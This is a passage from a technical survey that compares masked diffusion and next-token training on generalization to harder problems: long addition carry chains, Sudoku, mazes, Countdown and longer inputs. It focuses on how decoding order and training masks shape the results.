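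Data choices can greatly affect how autoregressive models do on related tasks. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small next-token models to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any working. Random multiplications seldom have very many or very few carries, so they skewed the training data to cover every possible number of carrying columns well. Even with this data, a single run without spaces between the digits got only 1 percent of answers right, while the best of three runs with spaces got 89 percent. They suggest that the space helps because the network can devote that position to predicting the next digit.

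The successful network computed an explicit carry. Satariyan and colleagues replaced the vector stored at one of these spaces with the vector from another multiplication that had a different carry but nearly the same column total. For one middle column, the predicted digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84 percent of cases. A next-token model can therefore learn to represent carries, given suitable data and formatting. The tests used multiplications drawn from the same distribution as the training ones, so they don't show how far this ability would extrapolate.

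An experiment that compares objectives on one data mix and one format can thus find a gap that another reasonable mix or format would shrink or reverse. Jeong and Park's comparison is informative because it includes a second data mix.

### Carry chains longer than any in training

In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) trained only masked diffusion models, so their results can't show which of the two objectives generalizes better. They do show how far masked diffusion can extrapolate on addition and how strongly this depends on the training masks and the decoding order. Each problem adds two 32-digit numbers, and the answer always has 33 digits, with a leading zero if needed. The models were two-layer Transformers with 350,000 parameters, trained for nearly 4,000 passes over 20,000 random sums, with masks only on the answer.

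Two random digits add up to nine one time in ten, so each extra column makes a chain about ten times rarer. By this estimate, the training set had about 50 sums with a chain of four or more columns, and most likely none with a chain of seven or more. Kim and No built test sets of 500 sums each, with chains of at least 4, 12, 20, 24 and 28 columns. All inputs are the same length, so only the depth of the dependencies changes.

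The experiments compared ordinary random masking with two newer schemes, PUMA and PAPL, which adapt training to confidence decoding. Confidence decoding produces only a small fraction of the possible masks, so with random masking, much of the training is on masks that seldom come up during decoding.

In *Stop Training for the Worst*, Kim, Geuter and colleagues (2026) change which answer tokens are masked during training. Their method, PUMA (Progressive UnMAsking), starts from a fully blank answer, ranks the blanks by the current model's confidence, and fills the highest-ranked ones with the correct tokens. It repeats this until the answer is complete and trains the model on every partial answer along the way. This made pretraining about 2.3 times faster for a 125-million-parameter model on school mathematics problems. They also proved that the best achievable predictions stay the same, because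 the choice of positions depends only on tokens that are already visible. But a real network is imperfect, and PUMA trains it less on partial answers that confidence decoding rarely produces.

PAPL (Planner Aware Path Learning) keeps the random masks and changes the weight on each prediction. Peng, Bezemek and colleagues (2025), in *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training*, introduced it after proving that the usual bound on a text's log-probability can fail under confidence decoding. In the version that Kim and No used, the penalty at blank $i$ is multiplied by

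$$1 + \alpha\,\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in M} p_j},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model currently gives to the correct token, $M$ is the set of blanks, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With two blanks at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, $\alpha = 1$ gives weights of 1.9 and 1.1, and $\alpha = 5$ gives 5.5 and 1.5. Predictions that the model already gets right therefore count for more. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, PAPL raised the share solved at the first attempt from 18.5 to 20.8 percent.

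On 10,000 ordinary sums, all three schemes got at least 99.9 percent of the answers fully correct. The table shows the results for long carry chains, using PAPL with $\alpha = 1$. "Lowest first" means the model filled in the answer from the units upwards, as people do on paper.

| Minimum chain length | Random masking, confidence | Random masking, lowest first | PUMA, confidence | PUMA, lowest first | PAPL, confidence | PAPL, lowest first |
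|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| 12 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.618 | 0.724 |
| 20 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.826 | 1.000 | 0.462 | 0.580 |
| 24 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.254 | 0.308 |
| 28 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

With random masking, the model was almost perfect on carry chains at least four times as long as any it is likely to have seen in training. This is rule extrapolation in the broad sense and the best result for masked diffusion on addition. Filling in the lowest digit first removed the remaining errors.

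That order works so well because the model can tell from each finished digit whether its column produced a carry. If $a$ and $b$ are the digits of the two numbers in the column to the right, and $c$ is the answer digit there, a carry arrives exactly when $a + b > c$. In the worked example, the thousands digits add up to 9 and the answer digit is 0, so a carry must have gone into the ten-thousands column. The model doesn't have to trace the carry back to the units. A chain of 28 columns becomes 28 short steps, each much like the steps it practised in training, when random masks often left the neighbouring answer digit visible.

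An autoregressive model can have the same advantage as masked diffusion if it writes its answers backwards, units first. In the usual order, it has to output the leading digit before any of the digits below it. A matched comparison would need next-token models trained with each digit order and a random-masking model, all using the same 20,000 sums. Until someone runs it, it remains possible that the 99 percent on the longest chains is due as much to the order of the digits as to the objective.

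### The confidence shortcut

The PAPL model scored 99.9 percent on ordinary sums and 2.6 percent on those with the longest carry chains. Ordinary sums are a weak test of whether a model has learned to add, because a much simpler procedure gets almost all of them right. Suppose a model computes each carry from only the nearest $w$ columns to the right. It can get a carry wrong only if the two digits in each of those columns add up to nine, which has a probability of $10^{-w}$ for random digits. The chance of this happening for any of the 33 answer digits is at most $33 \times 10^{-w}$. A model that uses only five columns can therefore get more than 99.9 percent of ordinary sums right and still be unable to follow a long carry.

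The PUMA model failed on 13 percent of the sums in the test set with chains of at least four columns. Only about 0.3 percent of random sums have such chains, so at that rate these failures would lower its average score on random sums by about 0.03 percentage points. A larger test set of random sums would measure that score more precisely, but the score would still look reassuring. To find the failure, Kim and No had to know what makes a sum hard and build tests around it. That is easy for addition, but people may not know what makes a problem hard in a domain where they can't solve the hard problems themselves.

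In an analysis of 2,281 long-chain sums for each of the PUMA and random-masking models, all 350 failures included a wrong digit at the head of a chain. Confidence decoding is liable to fill in the head early. Inside the chain, every answer digit is either 9 or 0 depending on a carry that the model hasn't resolved, so its confidence there is low. At the head, the two digits being added narrow the answer to two neighbouring values, and the model was often confident about which one was right.

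The PUMA model used the head's own digits to decide whether a carry was arriving. If they added up to 10 or more, it predicted as if one were, and if they added up to 8 or less, as if none were. In the worked example, the ten-thousands digits are 3 and 1, so this rule gives 4 when the answer is 5. With random digits, a column's own sum provides no information about the carry coming into it, so the rule is a guess. The PUMA model filled in the head before any digit in the chain in 751 of its sums, about a third. It followed the rule every time, and was right in 441 cases and wrong in 310. Kim and No call this a confidence shortcut, meaning that a rule that works on common cases keeps the model confident on rare ones where the rule fails. The random-masking model filled in the head that early in only 0.2 percent of its sums.

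The PUMA model could still follow a long carry, since it scored perfectly with lowest-first decoding. The training had mainly changed which digits the model predicted early. Kim and No also trained a linear classifier on the network's internal vectors to recognize positions where the incoming carry was already available locally. Using this classifier to set the decoding order raised the PUMA model's score from 141 correct answers out of 180 to all 180. The same method lowered the random-masking model's score from 175 to 167, so it doesn't help every model.

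The harm from PAPL was harder to reverse, since lowest-first decoding raised accuracy on the longest chains only from 2.6 to 3.0 percent. Many of the errors were inside the chain, where the model wrote a 9 instead of a 0 or a 0 instead of a 9. With the default strength, $\alpha = 5$, it solved essentially none of the long-chain sums in either order. Kim and No attribute this to digits with long dependencies starting with low confidence and so receiving too little weight for the network to learn them. That can't fully explain the result at $\alpha = 1$, where no blank can receive more than twice the weight of another. It is unclear why such a mild change in weighting had such a large effect.

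A bigger network did not cure the shortcut. With about 26 times as many parameters, PUMA's accuracy under confidence decoding rose from 0.868 to 0.988 on the test set with chains of at least 4 columns, but fell from 0.908 to 0.730 on the one with chains of at least 28. Extra computation at test time helped more:

- Drawing 128 answers per problem and counting a success if any was correct raised PUMA from 90 to 98 percent on the longest chains. That is still below what the random-masking model achieved with one answer, and it requires someone to recognize the correct answer.
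- Hiding each digit of a finished answer in turn, and replacing the least plausible one until no more changes were needed, raised PUMA to 99.9 percent. It left PAPL at about 3 percent.

Neither scheme is harmful on every task. In Kim and No's other experiments, PUMA improved accuracy on Sudoku but reduced it on mazes, nested expressions and a number puzzle. A model can also be most confident at positions whose prerequisites are still blank, and training it to fill those positions first strengthens its tendency to fill them too early.

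### The same failure in an 8-billion-parameter model

LLaDA's developers trained it with random masks on general text. Kim and No gave its base version four worked examples followed by a new 32-digit sum, with no further training. They tested 200 sums of each kind:

| Test sums | Confidence order (% correct) | Lowest first (% correct) | Random order (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 100 | 95 |
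| Chain of 4 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 87 |
| Chain of 8 | 87 | 99.5 | 56 |
| Chain of 20 | 97.5 | 100 | 53 |
| Chain of 24 | 94.5 | 99.5 | 48.5 |
| Chain of 28 | 91.5 | 100 | 48.5 |

With confidence decoding, LLaDA failed on 8.5 percent of the sums with a chain of 28, but it failed on none when it decoded in carry order. Fifteen of the 17 wrong answers had a wrong digit at the head of the chain. On average, LLaDA gave these wrong digits a probability of 0.96 and filled them in while half the chain was still blank. The shortcut can therefore appear without PUMA or PAPL, in a model that nobody trained specifically to add.

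Confidence decoding was still far better than random order, which failed on about half of the sums with chains of 20 or more. The model's confidence largely tracked the dependencies, but not reliably. Accuracy was lowest for chains of 8 and didn't fall steadily with chain length, so length can't be the only thing that made these sums difficult for LLaDA.

With the same weights, the model solves all, most or half of the sums with the longest carry chains, depending only on the decoding order. Decoding order alone could therefore determine the result of a comparison with next-token training.

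### Shortcuts in next-token models

Next-token training doesn't prevent this kind of shortcut. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that autoregressive language models add with a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead, and that it works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more. With two numbers, the next column leaves the carry undecided only if its digits add up to 9, which happens 10 percent of the time with random digits. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be as large as 2, so a digit sum of 8, 9, 18 or 19 leaves the carry undecided, which happens 20 percent of the time.

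Small next-token models can do better when they train on addition alone and write the lowest digit first. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes models trained to add two, three or four random numbers below 1,000 in this format. The test used sums in which every column produces the largest possible carry, such as 999 + 999. The models remained generally accurate, but less so when adding more numbers.

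How surprising this result is depends on how often such sums occurred in training. For two numbers, about 13 percent of random training examples have a carry in every column, so the test is barely out of distribution. For four numbers, every column has to carry a 3, which happens in about one in 9,000 random sums. Accuracy fell as the test cases became rarer in training, the same pattern that made resampling important in Jeong and Park's comparison.

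## Harder Sudoku puzzles and larger search problems

Addition problems can all be decoded in the same order, starting with the units. In Sudoku, the solver must fill a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. No single order works for every puzzle, because the first cell that the clues determine differs from puzzle to puzzle. Sudoku is also one of the few tasks on which researchers have trained next-token and masked diffusion models on easier problems and then compared them on harder ones. Kim and colleagues did this as part of a study of how difficult different masked predictions are.

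### Predictions that no fast algorithm can make

Some masks leave a problem that is practically impossible to solve. Kim and colleagues showed this using artificial data with two kinds of token. A generator first draws the "latent" tokens independently at random, then computes each "observation" token from a few of the latents. For example, each latent could be a point's colour, chosen from five options, and each observation could record whether two particular points have different colours.

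Next-token prediction is easy if the colours come first in the text. The colours are random, so the model can learn only how often each one occurs, and it can predict every observation by comparing two visible tokens. If a mask instead hides all the colours and leaves some of the observations visible, the model has to work out the colours from a list of pairs that differ, which is the graph colouring problem.

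The difficulty depends on how many differing pairs are visible. Suppose a link joins the two points in each such pair. With five colours, fewer than about 13.2 links per point carry too little information to recover the hidden colours. With more than 16, fast algorithms can recover them to a useful degree. Between these values, there is enough information, but no known fast algorithm can extract it. Assuming a conjecture from statistical physics about where such problems become hard, Kim and colleagues proved that, for a corresponding range of masking rates, a random mask has a substantial chance of leaving a problem of this kind.

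The difficulty comes from the direction of prediction, so a next-token model would face it too if the text listed the observations before the colours. Masked training requires a model to predict in both directions, whether or not both are feasible.

A trained model can still avoid many of the bad predictions by choosing the order in which it generates. In a related test, each observation recorded whether three latents were *not* all equal, so always answering "not all equal" would be right 75 percent of the time. With 100 latents and 200 observations, a masked diffusion model got 62.8 percent of the observations right when it generated in random order, worse than that constant answer, and 88.9 percent when it chose its own order.

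### Choosing the next cell

Kim and colleagues trained on Sudoku puzzles that can be solved with seven fixed strategies, without guessing. They trained one next-token model on the puzzles alone and another on puzzles with a solver-supplied order for filling the cells, so that it could learn which cell to fill next as well as which digit to put there. The masked diffusion models received no order information and had one-seventh as many parameters.

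| Model | Parameters | How it orders the cells | Training difficulty (% solved) | Harder puzzles (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 42 million | no order information | 9.73 | not reported |
| Next-token | 42 million | learned from a solver | 87.18 | 32.57 |
| Masked diffusion | 6 million | random | 6.88 | 3.62 |
| Masked diffusion | 6 million | highest top probability | 18.51 | 9.44 |
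| Masked diffusion | 6 million | largest gap between top two | 89.49 | 49.88 |

The last three rows use the same trained network. The gap rule does so much better because Sudoku often narrows a cell down to two digits, and one wrong digit makes the whole solution wrong. Suppose the model gives one cell a 50 percent chance of being 2 and a 48 percent chance of being 5, and gives another cell a 45 percent chance of being 7 and no more than 10 percent for any other digit. Confidence decoding fills the first cell, even though 5 is almost as likely as 2. The gap rule fills the second, where 7 is far more likely than any other digit.

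The gap rule doesn't always beat confidence decoding. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, confidence decoding scored 98.5 percent and the gap rule 98.3 percent. Decoding in random order scored 76.9 percent, and the next-token model with order information scored 91.2 percent.

Sudoku scores from different papers are hard to compare. Kim and colleagues note that an earlier study reported a score of 100 percent for a masked diffusion model of the same size as theirs, using confidence decoding. Their model solved 18.5 percent of its puzzles with the same decoding method, which suggests that the earlier puzzles were much easier.

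### Puzzles beyond the training strategies

The harder test set contains the puzzles that the selection left out. Each requires either a strategy that never occurred in training or guessing and backtracking. On held-out puzzles at the training difficulty, the two best models are only 2.3 percentage points apart, but on the harder puzzles the masked diffusion model leads by 17.3 points.

This is fairly direct evidence that masked diffusion can generalize better from easy problems to hard ones. Kim and colleagues believe the reason is that masked training poses far more prediction problems per puzzle, so the model learns more from the same data. That may be right, but the two models also differ in how they order the digits. The next-token model learned its order from a solver that uses only seven strategies and by construction can't finish the harder puzzles. On those puzzles, the model has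 to extrapolate the ordering as well as the rules of Sudoku. The masked diffusion model recomputes the order from its own probabilities after every digit.

The masked diffusion objective also did not help much without the right decoding rule. With random or confidence decoding, the masked diffusion model solved fewer of the harder puzzles than the next-token model. Training a bidirectional attention model on only the partial boards that the solver's order produces could separate the two explanations. If this model matched the masked diffusion model on harder puzzles, the extra masks would not be the cause.

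### Learning a score for whole answers

Neither of these models can revise a digit. In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024) used denoising to train IRED, a system that improves a complete answer over many steps. IRED learns an energy function $E_\theta(x,y)$, which assigns a single number to a problem $x$ and a candidate answer $y$. The number should be low when the answer fits the problem, so IRED solves the problem by searching for the $y$ with the lowest energy.

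An earlier system, IREM, learned its energy function by running the whole search during training and penalizing the final error, which was slow and unstable. IRED needs only one step at a time. It represents an answer as a list of numbers (nine per Sudoku cell, one for each digit) and adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the correct answer:

$$\tilde{y} = \sqrt{1-\sigma_k^2}\;y + \sigma_k\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \big\|\nabla_y E_\theta(x,\tilde{y},k) - \epsilon\big\|^2.$$

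The gradient $\nabla_y E_\theta$ points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest. Training makes it match the noise, so a small step in the opposite direction removes some noise. The index $k$ selects one of ten noise levels $\sigma_k$. Each level has its own energy landscape, smooth at high noise and sharp at low noise.

Denoising shapes the landscape only around correct answers, so some distant wrong answer could have even lower energy. To prevent this, Du and colleagues added a second loss that compares the correct answer with a deliberately corrupted one:

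$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log\frac{e^{-E^+}}{e^{-E^+}+e^{-E^-}}.$$

Here $E^+$ is the energy of the correct answer and $E^-$ is the energy of the corrupted one, with the same noise added to both. The penalty is about 0.69 when the two energies are equal and approaches zero as the corrupted answer's energy rises above the correct one's. Even with this loss, an invalid board had lower energy than the true solution on some Sudoku puzzles that IRED failed to solve.

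At test time, IRED solves a problem as follows:

1. Start from random noise on the smoothest landscape.
2. Compute $y' = y - \lambda_k \nabla_y E_\theta(x,y,k)$, where $\lambda_k$ is a step size, and replace $y$ with $y'$ only if this lowers the energy.
3. Repeat step 2 a total of $T$ times, rescale the answer, and go on to the next, sharper landscape.

A user can raise $T$ for harder problems without retraining. The table below compares IRED with IREM and an ordinary diffusion model that predicts answers directly. Each entry gives the result at the training difficulty, then on harder problems.

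| Task | Training problems → harder ones | Plain diffusion | IREM | IRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (% solved) | 31–42 clues → 17–34 clues | 66.1 → 10.3 | 93.5 → 24.6 | 99.4 → 62.1 |
| Graph connectivity (%) | up to 12 nodes → 18 nodes | 61.6 → 61.3 | 94.3 → 89.8 | 99.1 → 93.8 |
| Shortest path (%) | 15 nodes → 25 nodes | 45.2 → 46.9 | 90.4 → 88.4 | 92.6 → 91.9 |
| Matrix addition (error) | larger entries | 0.0071 → 0.5931 | 0.0003 → 0.0021 | 0.0002 → 0.0020 |
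| Matrix completion (error) | larger entries | 0.0219 → 0.2142 | 0.0183 → 0.2074 | 0.0174 → 0.2054 |
| Matrix inversion (error) | matrices more sensitive to small errors | 0.0115 → 0.2132 | 0.0108 → 0.2083 | 0.0095 → 0.2063 |

Sudoku is the strongest result. The graph results are weaker evidence because plain diffusion's shortest-path score also does not drop on larger graphs. Du and colleagues attribute this to the network that all three methods share, which passes information between neighbouring nodes and so works much the same way on a graph of any size. The shortest-path score also measures only whether the first move gets closer to the goal. On matrix completion and inversion, every method's error grows roughly ten- to twentyfold on the harder problems, where IRED's error is only 3 or 4 percent below that of plain diffusion.

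### The training objective or the repeated computation

Du and colleagues also removed parts of IRED one at a time, which gives some idea of where the Sudoku gain comes from:

| Version of IRED | Training difficulty (% solved) | Harder puzzles (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy diffusion steps instead of descent | 97.0 | 35.0 |
| One descent step per landscape | 98.8 | 45.1 |
| Many descent steps per landscape | 99.3 | 59.7 |
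| Many steps, trained with the contrastive loss | 99.4 | 62.1 |

The first three versions have the same denoising loss and differ only at test time, yet accuracy on harder puzzles rose by nearly 25 points across them. The contrastive loss added another 2.4 points. On shortest paths in larger graphs, many steps added 8.8 points and the contrastive loss added 4.0. On matrix inversion, going from 10 to 40 steps reduced the error on harder problems by only about 2 percent.

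Denoising probably contributed as well. Like IRED, IREM searches for a low-energy answer at test time, but it solved 24.6 percent of the harder Sudoku puzzles, compared with 62.1 percent for IRED. Part of that difference may come from IRED's series of energy landscapes, which IREM lacks. But a recurrent network trained without denoising solved 28.6 percent, nearly three times as many as plain diffusion. None of these comparisons includes a next-token model.

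*Breaking Diffusion* (Yu, Byun and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the training loss from that of the test-time procedure more cleanly, though only on puzzles as hard as those in training. The task is Countdown, where the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The model learns to restore answers in which some correct tokens have been replaced with random ones. At test time it starts from a random draft, then repeatedly adds noise to its best draft so far, produces a new complete draft, and keeps it only if it scores better.

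The score comes from the same network, after correcting for the extra probability it gives a token already in the draft. Take the draft `2 + 3 = 6`, and suppose the rest of the sum makes 5 five times as likely as 6. If the training noise makes a token ten times as likely to appear in the draft when it is correct as when a particular other token is correct, the network will still give 6 twice the probability of 5. Dividing the odds for 6 by the known factor of ten recovers the five-to-one odds in favour of 5.

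Yu and colleagues trained networks with two different losses and ran each with two procedures, always using the network 128 times per problem. The results are for Countdown with five numbers:

| Training loss | Standard diffusion sampling (% solved) | Draft refinement (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard uniform-noise diffusion | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Restoring every token of the draft | 22.5 | 44.4 |

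Both changes help, and the change of procedure helps more. Both losses are denoising losses, so the table doesn't compare denoising with next-token training. Yu and colleagues made that comparison by training a next-token model with the same number of parameters, 6 million. With four numbers, it solved 31.9 percent of the problems, compared with 43.7 percent for a masked diffusion model and 73.3 percent for a uniform-noise one. With five numbers, the scores were 4.3, 5.8 and 6.7 percent, in the same order. Ordinary denoising models therefore did clearly better on the medium-difficulty problems but only slightly better on the hardest.

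Draft refinement solved 93.9 percent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a large collection of difficult puzzles, but only 68.6 percent when the model accepted every new draft instead of only better ones. The next-token baseline, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on the same puzzles, solved 1.6 percent. It had no information about the order of deductions. Supplying that information raised Kim and colleagues' next-token model from 10 to 87 percent, so the LLaMA result is a poor guide to what next-token training can do on Sudoku.

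Extra computation at test time can substitute for extra training. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes models that pass their data through the same layers several times at each denoising step. A model trained with two passes produced valid Sudoku boards 83.2 percent of the time. With three passes at test time, it reached 91.6 percent, close to the 92.4 percent of a model trained with three. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) reports a related pattern in a different kind of solver. The standard version took longer on puzzles that need more successive rounds of deduction (a correlation of 0.85).

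### Changes to the training noise alone

The training objective can matter a great deal even when the network and test procedure stay the same. Diffusion models for puzzles normally see the clues without noise during training. Jung (2026), in *Noise Your Prompt*, added noise to the clues too in most training examples, but always supplied clean clues at test time. With 10,000 training puzzles, this change raised the share of 40-clue puzzles solved from 68.5 to 91.2 percent, and the share of 30-clue puzzles from 3.7 to 24.7 percent. In a single-run comparison on the 40-clue puzzles, the standard method needed about ten times as much data to match the results of training with noisy clues.

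Most of the benefit of noise came from solving puzzles with degraded clues. When Jung removed the clues from the loss, so that the model no longer had to restore them, noise still raised accuracy on 40-clue puzzles from 63.3 to 87.7 percent. Restoring clues gives a model practice at running a rule backwards, from the answer to the question. This practice was suggested earlier as the reason denoising helps, but here it can explain only the smaller part of the benefit. Jung appears to have trained a separate model for each difficulty, so the 30-clue result does not show transfer from easier puzzles. With 1,000 training puzzles, even the best setting solved only 0.2 percent of the 30-clue puzzles.

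How noise changes during training can matter even more. Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*, gave a denoising network a memory carried from one step to the next. They trained it on runs of 20 to 160 steps and let it take up to 10,000 at test time, where it solved 99.9 percent of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. The model generalized to longer runs than it was trained on, but the test puzzles were no harder than the training puzzles.

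Four training schedules gave very different results when the noise at test time fell gradually:

- Noise that fell steadily over each training run led to 99.5 percent solved.
- Full noise at every training step led to 82.7 percent.
- A random noise level at every step led to 20.6 percent.
- Training without noise led to none solved.

At test time, the network trained on steadily falling noise did slightly better when the noise stayed at its maximum. The noise had to be fresh at each step, since reusing one sample throughout lowered the network's score to 37.6 percent. Drozdova and colleagues interpret the noise as a way to explore possible solutions. In Drozdova's earlier *Can Continuous-Time Diffusion Models Generate and Solve Globally Constrained Discrete Problems?* (2026), ordinary diffusion models had to generate complete Sudoku grids without clues. At most 0.4 percent of the grids were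 valid with deterministic generation, and about 13 percent with the best amount of added randomness.

### High scores and harder tests

Near-perfect scores on Sudoku-Extreme are weaker evidence of general reasoning than they seem. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) solved 99.996 percent of the test puzzles with a version of a 1980s energy function that they trained for 42 milliseconds on one graphics processor. They caution against using Sudoku and mazes to judge whether techniques based on repeated computation will scale.

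Much of the recent work on recurrent solvers, including *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026), uses these same benchmarks. Recurrent solvers did worse in a test on larger grids. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) trained them only on 9×9 puzzles. The model it introduces, which is built to treat all digits interchangeably, solved none of the 16×16 or 25×25 puzzles. It still got 52 and 31 percent of individual cells right, respectively, far above chance, so it had carried over something about the rules.

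### Mazes, Countdown and Sudoku with confidence-aligned training

Kim and No extended their addition experiments to puzzles. They again compared random masking with PUMA and PAPL, which both adapt training to confidence decoding. For each task, all three methods used the same data, architecture and number of training steps.

| Test | Random masking (%) | PAPL (%) | PUMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with corridors of 60 cells or more, confidence order | 93.0 | 56.0 | 67.5 |
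| The same mazes, dead ends first | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Countdown, all problems | 53.0 | 51.8 | 31.7 |
| Countdown, 1 to 3 known solutions | 19.0 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Countdown, 11 or more known solutions | 98.1 | 98.1 | 36.4 |
| Sudoku, blank cells correct | 62.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| Sudoku, blank cells correct in the hardest 1% | 35.7 | 37.2 | 60.9 |

In the maze task, the model marks which cells lie on the only path from start to goal. Unless a dead end is the start or the goal, it can't be on that path, so the model can rule it out, then rule out any new dead ends this creates, until only the path remains. Decoding in this order almost eliminated the errors on mazes with long corridors. With confidence decoding, the models had to judge some cells in the middle of a corridor before its ends. In the middle, the true path looks just like a passage that leads nowhere. In the failures that Kim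 and No analysed, PUMA erased part of the true path 97 percent of the time and PAPL did so every time. Models trained with random masking more often added a false branch.

PUMA failed differently on Countdown, where it did worst on the easiest problems, those with many solutions. Decoding one equation at a time didn't fix this. But when Kim and No revealed a random half of a correct solution, the same model completed 99.2 percent of the problems. It could continue a consistent chain of calculations but had trouble starting one. PAPL was only slightly worse than random masking on Countdown and made no real difference on Sudoku.

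PUMA helped on Sudoku, most of all on the hardest puzzles. Kim and No suggest that a confident Sudoku prediction usually supplies a reliable constraint for the remaining cells, so training that favours such predictions reinforces a useful strategy. Confidence decoding also beat the orders they derived from a conventional solver. But they measured the share of blank cells filled correctly, so an unsolved board could still score 75%. They also used only the top-probability ranking, which did badly on Kim and colleagues' puzzles, so it is unclear how much PUMA would add with the gap rule.

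### Why Sudoku may favour two-sided prediction

Any cell in a Sudoku row, column or box can be deduced from the other eight, so the model practises the same rule whichever cells are masked. In the colouring example, by contrast, computing an observation from two colours is trivial, but recovering the colours from the observations can be infeasible. The extra predictions in masked training are therefore more likely to help when each value in a rule is equally easy to compute from the others.

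Deductions in Sudoku also don't follow reading order. A next-token model that fills the grid from the top left can see all the clues, but the first blank may depend on a chain of deductions that runs through the bottom right. The model then has to complete that chain internally before it writes any digits. A masked diffusion model can fill in the easy cells first and use them to solve the rest. Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that large masked diffusion models tend to fill the easier Sudoku blanks first.

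Next-token training can also use a good order, as Kim and colleagues showed by supplying one from a solver. That requires a solver for the training puzzles, and the learned order may not carry over to puzzles that need other strategies. Masked diffusion chooses its order using the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need a solver. This is an advantage when people can solve only the easy problems, provided the probabilities still indicate a good order on the hard ones. Following them was enough to solve half of the harder Sudoku puzzles, but in mazes with long corridors it caused even the model trained with random masking to make errors that a better order avoided.

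## Longer inputs and deeper expressions

A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, and Kim and No lengthened the carry chains in their sums without lengthening the numbers, so neither task tests longer inputs. Longer problems put tokens at positions that did not occur in training and usually take more steps to solve. Most diffusion models also need a maximum answer length set before generation starts.

### Why length is a separate test

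Attention ignores token order unless something marks it, so most Transformers add position information to each token. The simplest scheme learns a separate vector for every position, but a model trained on 20 positions has no useful vector for the 21st. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes next-token models trained to sort lists of 16 numbers and then tested on lists of other lengths. According to the paper, models must leave out position encodings to generalize in this way. That seems too strong, because Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, used a suitable position encoding and data format to get ordinary Transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training.

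Masked diffusion models also can't normally use the remedy of leaving out position encodings. A next-token model can still tell positions apart through causal attention, because the first token can draw only on itself, the second on two tokens, and so on. Masked diffusion models normally use full attention, so without position information, `12 + 9` and `21 + 9` would be the same collection of tokens, and the network would have to make the same prediction for every blank.

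A separate obstacle is that a Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in one pass. Writing out the intermediate steps gets around this limit. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* that ordinary fine-tuning on short problems generalized poorly to longer ones at every model size. Large pretrained models did much better when the prompt contained examples with the steps written out.

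Success on longer problems is also fragile. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it depended heavily on the random initial weights and the order of the training data, both of which are independent of the training objective.

### Letting the answer grow

Padding lets a masked diffusion model write an answer shorter than the number of blanks it starts with, but not longer. The usual remedy, according to Kuleshov and colleagues, is block diffusion, in which the model writes blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. The answer can then be as long as necessary, but the model has less freedom to choose the order in which it writes tokens. Gemma Diffusion's blocks are 256 tokens long, so if a sum has a 300-digit answer, the model has to write the leading digits before the units, unless the format reverses the number.

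Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion*, kept the free order and let the sequence grow from nothing. Their method, FlexMDM, deletes some tokens during training and masks others. From `12 + 9 = 21` it might produce `1 + _ = 2`, where the 9 is masked and two other digits are missing altogether. The network learns which token belongs in each blank and how many tokens are missing from each gap. If $k$ tokens are missing and the network predicts $g$, the penalty is, up to a constant factor,

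$$g - k\log g,$$

which is lowest on average when $g$ equals the average number missing from such gaps. To generate text, the model starts from an empty string and repeatedly inserts blanks where it expects missing tokens, filling in some of them as it goes.

This helped most when the positions of items in the sequence were not known in advance. In one test, the model received a list of cells in a maze and had to connect them with a valid path. With two cells, an ordinary masked diffusion model succeeded 68.4 percent of the time and FlexMDM 92.3 percent. With 12 cells, those rates fell to 24.2 and 90.0 percent. The ordinary model has to assign each given cell to a position in the sequence before the number of steps between cells is settled. The maze never changed, so the test doesn't show whether either model could handle a larger one.

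The researchers also converted LLaDA to the new method. After both models were fine-tuned on the same school mathematics problems, the converted model solved 67 percent of the GSM8K test problems and the original solved 58 percent. Variable length may not account for the whole gain, because the converted model had extra training on text that was half mathematical, which the original apparently did not get. *Insertion Language Models* (2025) describes a related approach that inserts actual tokens one at a time. This approach beat both next-token and masked diffusion models on planning tasks but did slightly worse than next-token models on ordinary text.

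In principle, insertion matters more as strings get longer. Yang and colleagues proved that, for a language of matched brackets, a model that can insert tokens anywhere can generate every string in the language and nothing else. Any given next-token Transformer has a length beyond which it can't be guaranteed to do this. Ordinary masked diffusion has a similar difficulty because it must fix the number of tokens between two matching brackets in advance. The advantage therefore comes from the ability to insert tokens, which masked training alone doesn't provide.

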